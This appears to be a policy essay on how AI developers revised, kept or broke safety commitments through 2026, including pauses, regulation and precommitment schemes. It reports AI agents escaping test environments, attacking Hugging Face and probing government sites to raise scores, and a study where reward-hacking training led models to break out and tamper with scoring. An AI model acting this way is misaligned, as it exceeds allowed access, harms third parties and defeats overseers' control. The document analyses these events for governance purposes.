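The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two public documents. One is a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. The other is a risk report every three to six months, in which the company must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

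Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and says his main aim was to correct design flaws. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is a serious objection to strict promises, because the people who judge whether a danger exists may themselves suffer if they find one.

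By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to crossing one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold and a higher one with a single threshold based on the higher one. Anthropic was still examining the danger. It had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its more capable models, and the new risk reports cover the same subject.

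### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers other than Anthropic had also promised to stop in extreme cases. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The pledge was voluntary, but if all 16 had trusted one another to keep it, none would have had to fear pausing alone.

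OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk in the world and leave OpenAI's own safeguards less able to reduce it.

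These conditions prevent a race to the bottom between two companies that both follow them, since each would have to stay safer than the other. They give less protection against a careless company that doesn't follow them. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. OpenAI could then argue that letting its own filters drop to 80% would add little risk, because anyone they blocked could use the rival's model. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI's model were more capable or easier to use than the rival's.

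OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards three months later, when it released ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as though it could. Like Anthropic in May, OpenAI kept its promise despite the uncertainty.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later, but Google DeepMind had promised less than Anthropic and so had less to retract. Google DeepMind also added safeguards in August 2025, when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an early alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction. But in March 2025 it had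 released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it, describing the release as experimental.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he wanted rules based on how risky a model's use was and on better evidence about where AI was heading, and he asked a group of experts to help.

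California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a minimum level of safety, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

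Newsom's veto fits the favorable account of waiting better than most decisions to delay. A year later, after the experts had reported, he signed a law. But that law is much weaker than the bill he vetoed, and a company can comply with it while promising little. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on whether disclosure leads to stronger rules, which no one could know when he signed the law.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Many of these duties were set to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products to August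 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The reason was fair, because a law that companies cannot practically follow does little good. But European institutions had chosen the original date and were partly responsible for the preparations, and their own lateness became the reason for more delay. The case is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because the postponed duties mostly concern other harms. The EU did not postpone its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them.

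### Drift, correction or empty promises

The revisions could be the drift that the claim about path dependence predicts. Each change had a reason that was acceptable on its own, but Anthropic eventually accepted an argument it had explicitly rejected at the start. Every version before the last was only a modest change from the previous one, so nobody would have had to abandon the promise all at once. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments further.

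Companies have also reversed promises outside their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Similar changes at four companies suggest that they faced common pressures, but they could also have each sincerely concluded that democracies need AI for defense.

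Karnofsky favors a second reading, that the companies corrected badly designed promises. He argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, and that a bad promise can force a company to spend effort on the wrong safeguards. He also thinks a company that stopped alone in the current political climate would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for rivals, or dropped it openly. They think dropping it openly was best, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each increase in risk was small. They also note that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

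The final step is harder to describe as drift because Anthropic was open about it. In a typical case of drift, nobody considers the combined effect of the steps. The people who rewrote this policy knew they were giving up the promise to pause, explained why, and listed the earlier changes in the document. They made the decision deliberately, though it may have been wrong.

A weakness in Karnofsky's case for acting early is that expecting to give in later can cause people to give in sooner than they needed to, even when the expectation is accurate. He does not believe that any frontier company will significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy, and concludes that it is better to admit this now. O'Donoghue and Rabin's moviegoer, who uses the ticket on the worst movie, reasons the same way.

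The third reading is that the promises never bound anyone. Anthropic's board could always change the policy, and no outsider could enforce it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, endorses a description of the company as no longer pretending that there were limits at which it would pause alone. He considers it more honest to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, is harsher, saying in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

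People had good reason to take Anthropic's promise to pause literally. The 2023 policy contains the words "we commit to pause", and *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, calls this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and says the company is adopting the policy unilaterally. Karnofsky understates what the company wrote when he calls the old commitments "implied" and regrets that people saw them as unbreakable.

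But the promises did have some effect. Anthropic installed filters that it probably would not have built otherwise, and it said the cost was reasonable. The record so far suggests that companies kept promises that required moderate effort and revised the ones that might have required them to stop. If that is right, the third reading holds only for the most important promises, and a company's record of keeping easier promises is weak evidence that it will keep harder ones.

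Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off training its next model complicates all three readings. The company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally nine months earlier, so no commitment of that kind forced the decision. A company can therefore slow down without a promise, but if it relies on its leaders' judgment each time, it is exposed to every pressure the promise was meant to guard against.

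### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's specific complaints include that Anthropic dropped its pause commitments and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

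The signatories include Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Steven Pinker, who in 2018 advised against building dangerous AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The list had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. People who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop can both dislike a company's claim to be the safe one, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of any particular explanation for the revisions.

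Anthropic announced the February 2026 rewrite and explained it at length, so the word "quietly" is unfair to it. The word better fits some earlier changes. The 2024 version widened the exception for rivals in a footnote, and the 2025 change to the security standard also amended a footnote, although Anthropic listed that one in its record of changes. In lobbying on SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic asked for changes that would remove some of the state's powers to act before any harm occurred. After the legislature adopted several of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The Center's political arm had co-sponsored the bill, so it was not neutral in that dispute.

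Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that risk depends on the whole industry. In September 2026, a spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace the release of powerful models together. That position is consistent with dropping a promise to pause alone, but it does not address the charge that Anthropic itself helps set the pace, which is stronger against a leading company than against one struggling to keep up.

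### What would tell the readings apart

Internal records could show whether Anthropic began to doubt its promise before or after the promise put its plans at risk. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, which suggests that it was not a last-minute excuse. But that same month, Anthropic warned that its next model might well require ASL-3 safeguards, so stricter requirements were already a real prospect.

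The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is honestly correcting mistakes should sometimes find that a rule for stopping was too weak. Anthropic did add thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for weapons development by states in 2025, which counts in its favor, but it removed or raised some of the same thresholds in 2026. Most of the lasting additions concern disclosure and oversight, which make it easier for outsiders to see the risk but do not oblige anyone to stop. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

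Anthropic's new promises can help test whether its revisions are corrections or drift. By April 2026, it had met two of its roadmap goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. It has also written that it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Missing an important goal and reporting the failure without lowering the goal would favor correction. If it instead lowered the goal shortly before the deadline, for another plausible reason, the case for drift would be much stronger.

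Anthropic's remaining promise to delay may be harder to test. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it can make a strong case for safety. Karnofsky admits that it is very hard to know what competitors have built, especially when they use their best models only internally. A company that is never certain of its lead could keep this promise for years without having to delay a model.

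## Warning incidents and the slowdowns of 2026

A company that no longer promises to pause may still pause when something goes visibly wrong. Many people who doubt that AI will end in catastrophe count on this. They expect small failures to frighten the people in charge into acting long before a disaster, even if those people have repeatedly refused to act until then. If they are right, drifting into catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

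### Whether warnings change minds

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, defended this view in a 2019 conversation that the research group AI Impacts published. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so most problems would appear first in systems too weak to do much damage. Researchers would then fix them, since they don't want a catastrophe. Shah estimated about a 90% chance that AI would turn out safe even without extra work by people who focus on long-term risks.

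Warnings help more when they are common and when people are likely to act on them. Suppose small visible failures are ten times as common as catastrophes, and each has a 50% chance of making people stop the dangerous activity for good. If the activity otherwise continues, the chance that a catastrophe comes before people stop is 1/(1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 17%. If each failure has only a 5% chance of stopping people, that figure rises to 67%, even though warnings are just as frequent.

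This calculation assumes that people's response to each warning is independent of their response to the others. Suppose instead that people are equally likely to stop at the first warning or to ignore every one. The average chance of a response is still 50%, but the risk rises from 17% to about 55%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that people would respond in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no comparable signal before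 AI matched people at most intellectual tasks.

Nate Soares, who then ran the same institute, argued in 2022 that even a serious accident, which people in the field call a "warning shot", probably wouldn't change much. His example was the COVID-19 pandemic, which, whatever its cause, showed how much harm a new virus can do. Governments had still not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The American government did order a halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in May 2025, but that was more than five years after the pandemic began, which would be a very long time in AI development.

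History offers support for both sides. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the drug for safety, and the law did not require it to. The drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Reformers had sought a stronger drug law since 1933, and within a year of the deaths Congress passed one that made companies show a new drug was safe before selling it.

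In 1983, Soviet engineers found that the control rods in one type of nuclear reactor could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. The designers told other plants about the problem and planned changes, but had not made them when the dangerous conditions arose at Chernobyl in April 1986. A review for the International Atomic Energy Agency later found that people had widely believed those conditions would never arise.

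The 1937 warning had obvious victims and an obvious cause, and reformers had a bill ready. The 1983 warning was a measurement known to specialists, and the reactors kept running. These two cases suggest that a warning is more likely to work if it is public and somebody has already prepared a response, though they can't show how often warnings work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that it had not released. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), AI agents running on these models escaped a closed test environment onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, because it might have material that would help them complete the test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent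 hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to examine the incident, described the agents as seeking a better score, not carrying out a longer-term scheme.

According to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, published on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools for detecting such behavior but had not used them on this test because it underestimated the system. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The delay matters for Shah's argument, which depends on somebody noticing small failures, because OpenAI nearly missed a large one.

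OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and on August 4 the British government's AI Security Institute reported another involving an Anthropic model. Gizmodo pointed out that Anthropic's three incidents might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not announced its own first. OpenAI's disclosure worked as a warning should, by exposing other failures, but it also showed that earlier warnings had occurred without anyone responding to them.

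### The August pauses

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. Astra had played no part in the break-in. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

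Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

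The largest hold didn't last long. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the big run on August 28 and held back only some smaller experiments. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, judged its safeguards good enough and planned to release the model soon.

The break-in caused at least part of this slowdown, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the break-in, including research runs in which models could execute code. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Altman said that no single event was decisive. Fortune (2026) also reported that the company's framework had already committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level.

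The framework's role is important because companies had tended to keep their easier safety promises and revise the ones that might make them stop. OpenAI had made a promise that might make it stop, and it paused. But the pause was short, so it doesn't show what the company would do if meeting its own standard took a year.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On August 31, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that most of this training had resumed, but that some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. In April, before the summer's incidents, it had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, such as tasks that were broken or that models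 could cheat on.

### Repairing the cause

Anthropic tested whether cheating in training might lead to incidents like those of the summer. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with how it was scored. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

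This is good evidence for Shah's view, because researchers used a visible failure to find a likely cause before it did great harm. But Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause. It also admits that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, so a company can fail to remove a problem even when it understands it fairly well.

OpenAI reported an even more encouraging result from a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, so Astra's score mainly shows that the company had addressed a danger it already knew about.

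On September 20, another OpenAI agent got out a different way, through a gap it found in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training, but it reached the public internet and used a chatbot there, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had restarted its big training run under stricter security rules 23 days earlier.

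### The letter and the September statements

The incidents also led people to speak publicly. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki both signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. After the August pauses, the commentator Roon, who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the letter had worked and urged companies to act next time before any "absurd loss of control events".

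On September 12, the heads of four leading developers said within nine hours that they supported slowing down. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. In an interview Fortune released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

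This looks much like the signal that Yudkowsky thought would never come. Employees and executives could see that their rivals were worried too, so it became much easier to say that they were worried themselves. Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of human-level AI, not accidents, so the events don't refute his prediction. But they show that people in the AI industry don't always behave like the students who sat quietly in the smoke.

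That night, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the statements were a trick for the election season or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules in the companies' favor.

This was a fair challenge, and the companies partly met it. OpenAI announced a second pause about two weeks later. Anthropic had promised on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and according to Amodei, it had begun doing so by November. It also announced its longest delay on November 30, almost four weeks after the midterm elections, when a campaign trick would no longer have been useful. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed legislation, so the company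 may still have hoped to influence the rules.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's safety case (its structured argument that the system was safe enough) assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The September 20 incident disproved that assumption, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

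The announcement came within hours of the disclosure that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

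OpenAI described how it was resuming frontier training on October 23, about four weeks later. In the meantime, it had used its strongest models to look for weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The pause therefore allowed OpenAI to look for faults beyond the one that had caused it.

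The American government did not join in. That same week, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and wanted to stay ahead. Amodei thinks that lead makes a slowdown feasible, but Trump used it as a reason not to slow down, and he could keep doing so for as long as the lead lasts.

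### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining until at least January. This decision was different because no new accident had caused it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to other projects, including alignment.

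Amodei also added an experimental rule. According to Lotz, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The rule is meant to be a small first step toward a limit on recursive self-improvement. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards that would develop as models become more powerful, and limits on how far AI intelligence should surpass human intelligence.

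Anthropic was better placed financially than most companies to delay. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's $81 billion share sale had taken place less than two weeks earlier. This fits the argument that commercial success can make stopping easier, but it also makes the delay weak evidence about what a company would do if it were short of money or falling behind.

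| When the company announced it | What it held back | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | It restarted the large run on August 28 |
| August 31 (Anthropic) | Riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Most of it had resumed by the announcement |
| Late September (OpenAI) | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | It described resuming on October 23 |
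| November 30 (Anthropic) | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | It may start in January 2027 |

Both companies kept releasing new models during these months. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model OpenAI had held back in August, was available by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before it announced its delay. The delay affected only a future generation, so customers kept the models they already had.

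### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project estimated how long Anthropic's two November measures will delay dangerous AI. Lifland reports a median estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low.

A six-week delay can slow progress by only a few days because Anthropic delayed a single training run, not its research. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model may be better when training starts than it would have been in November. If the effects of such delays added up, it would take about 12 of them to gain a month.

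The 14-day wait matters more, provided Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly taking over its own development. In that case, Lifland's team expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The second delay is longer than 14 days because the rule requires each model to wait before it can help build the next, and the lost time accumulates.

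These estimates measure how much later certain capabilities arrive, but a delay can achieve more than that. Suppose Anthropic's next model would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and six weeks of security and alignment work reduced it to 4%. The delay would have removed a fifth of that risk, while the capabilities would arrive less than three days later. If the work achieved nothing, the only benefit would be those two or three days. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell yet which of these cases is closer to the truth.

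The estimates also leave out the example a company sets for its competitors and for governments. Lifland considers practice a separate benefit of the 14-day rule, since a company that has tried a short wait will know more about how to carry out a long one. Moving 100 people to other work may also slow Anthropic's research, and an estimate based on one delayed training run would not include that effect.

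### Correction or interruption

The slowdowns of 2026 disproved the prediction that AI companies would always find a reason to go ahead. No leading developer had joined the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but in 2026 two of them stopped important work several times, and one did so without a new incident. They gave up research time and computing power, and moved skilled employees to safety work.

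But the companies never stopped for long, and they decided for themselves when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

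Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but not a big enough one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei argues that Anthropic's good practices raise standards across the industry. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's success also draws other companies into racing toward superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it.

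The weight of these criticisms depends on the size of the danger. A few weeks of repairs after each incident may be a proportionate response if the remaining risk is small. But Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and if he is right, the slowdowns of 2026 gained very little of the time needed.

Other critics question the motives behind the pauses. Nolan says the two companies appear to be competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers leave. This could well be true, and Amodei hopes this kind of competition will spread good practices. A company that pauses for its reputation still gets the benefit of the pause, but it may stop pausing when the public loses interest.

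A pause can become part of a harmful series of steps, because restarting is also a step. After each incident, a company can repair the fault, truthfully say the system is safer than before, and continue. NASA did something similar when it changed the putty around the space shuttle's O-rings and kept flying the shuttle. OpenAI's announcement that it expects more pauses may show that it has learned to be careful, but it may also mean escapes are becoming a normal part of AI development.

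OpenAI and Anthropic have so far done better than NASA did with the O-rings, since they looked for causes and for faults that had not yet led to an accident. Some changes outlasted the pauses, such as closer monitoring of training at OpenAI and outside evaluators at Anthropic. The next slowdown may be easier because each company will already have the tools to notice a problem and will have survived a pause. In that case, path dependence would favor caution.

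### What would count as a clear answer

No number of successful pauses could disprove a claim about what *can* happen, but the record can test the stronger claim that AI developers are drifting toward a catastrophe they would reject.

A company would clearly refute the claim by refusing to continue when every ordinary reason favored going ahead. Suppose a company has set a written limit on the total risk it will run, and its next model would exceed that limit. There has been no recent accident, the model is profitable, and a rival is only weeks behind. If the company holds the model back until outside experts agree that the risk has fallen, even after the rival takes the lead, it will have broken the series at the point where the claim predicts the series will continue. One such company would refute the claim only for itself, but several of them, or a government that imposed the same limit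 on all developers, would refute it for the industry.

A clear confirmation would be a catastrophe after a long series of decisions to go ahead, with records showing that each decision had seemed reasonable at the time but that the total risk exceeded what the decision-makers had said they would accept. By then, the knowledge might be useless, so weaker signs matter more. If incidents as serious as the one at Hugging Face led to a two-week pause in 2026, a two-day pause in 2027 and only a blog post in 2028, companies would be getting used to the danger. Longer pauses after smaller incidents would be evidence of the opposite.

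Anthropic's next decision will provide some early evidence. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning. In November, it gave an earliest date for pretraining, which is a weaker safeguard because the date will arrive whether or not the work is finished. If Anthropic starts in January after showing that its security and alignment have improved enough, the delay will have worked as a safety measure. If they have not improved enough, the company will have to either delay again or justify going ahead.

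## Rules that govern a whole series of decisions

Delaying one training run deals with only one step in a series. When the delay ends, the company still has the same investors and rivals, and it could go ahead with the next step for the same reasons as before. To prevent a harmful series, people have to decide in advance what will happen at later steps.

Settling a decision in advance is called *precommitment*. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used Homer's Ulysses as the model. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The economist Thomas Schelling described a modern arrangement at a Denver clinic for people addicted to cocaine. A patient could leave a letter confessing to the addiction, which a doctor, for example, might address to the state medical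 board. The clinic tested patients at random times and mailed the letter if it found cocaine.

The worked example with a gain of 1 per step and a loss of 40 shows why the commitment has to cover the whole series. A company that weighs the full risk stops after step 4, but an evaluator who counts only the increase in risk thinks every further step is worth about 0.8. Suppose the company agrees at the start to forfeit 1 for each step after the fourth. The evaluator then also stops after step 4, and the company loses nothing by its own values, because it never wanted to take step 5. If the forfeit applied only to step 5, the evaluator would accept it once to reach the later steps, each of which seems to be worth about 0.8.

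In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster put more weight on the fact that constitution writers often want to bind others and not themselves. An AI company that proposes a law may likewise expect it to hold back its rivals more than itself.

### Limits on total risk

A limit on total risk prevents the error of resetting the baseline, because every step uses part of the same allowance. With an allowance of 5%, the company in the worked example could take four steps, which use 4.9%. It could not take a fifth, even if that step were only slightly riskier than the fourth.

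Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered such limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, while a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

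The wording of a threshold can determine whether it limits the total increase in risk. One of their examples is a rule that the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points. Unless the rule measures the increase from a fixed date, a company could obey it with every release while the chance of damage kept rising.

A low limit on total risk also requires a very low limit for each month. If a government would accept a 10% risk from three companies over 30 months, each company could incur only about 0.12% a month, less than an eighth of the 1% that the AI Futures Project used as an example. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI company that finely. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk limit would be ideal, but lists it last of four options because it needs the most preparation and because a government could make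 the subjective assessments incompetently or maliciously.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described a way to set the trigger for action in advance. A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had this form.

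Such a commitment addresses procrastination and endless waiting for evidence, because people decide what evidence is enough before they have a finished product to lose. It also lets people who expect different futures agree. Suppose a company would lose 20 units of value by stopping. An executive who sees a 5% chance of reaching the trigger expects to lose only 1 unit by signing. A colleague who puts the chance at 80% can sign the same document and consider it essential.

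IFP, a think tank, proposes a rule of this kind for slowing AI development. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would then get incentives to move resources from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

An if-then commitment fails if nobody can tell whether the trigger has been reached, or if the company rewrites the commitment as the trigger approaches, as some companies have done. Constitutions limit rewriting by requiring delays and large majorities. A company could similarly let itself tighten its rules immediately but loosen them only after a year's notice. It could still correct mistakes, but it could not suddenly loosen a rule in the weeks before the rule first applied.

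### Outside judges

Under a system based on safety cases, a company must convince outsiders that a model will not cause serious harm or escape control, and it must stop if they are not convinced. Outsiders decide because a company that judges its own models can always find its own reasons sufficient. This system puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove that launching was unsafe.

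Outsiders also need to know what the company is doing. Embedded evaluators, like those now working inside Anthropic, can check whether a company's precautions work as described. If staff have come to see a departure from the rules as normal, evaluators may still notice it, although those who stay for years could get used to it too.

Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In Schelling's example, evaluators without that power would be carrying out the tests with no letter to mail. They can still warn the public if their contract allows it, which is a weaker penalty but still matters to a company that markets itself as safe.

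The judges also need standards, which hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory system OpenAI proposed. OpenAI described in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure danger, where the thresholds would be or who would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to work out much of this.

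### Waiting periods

If each AI model helps to build the next, decision-makers have less time at every step. Amodei proposes to counter this by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

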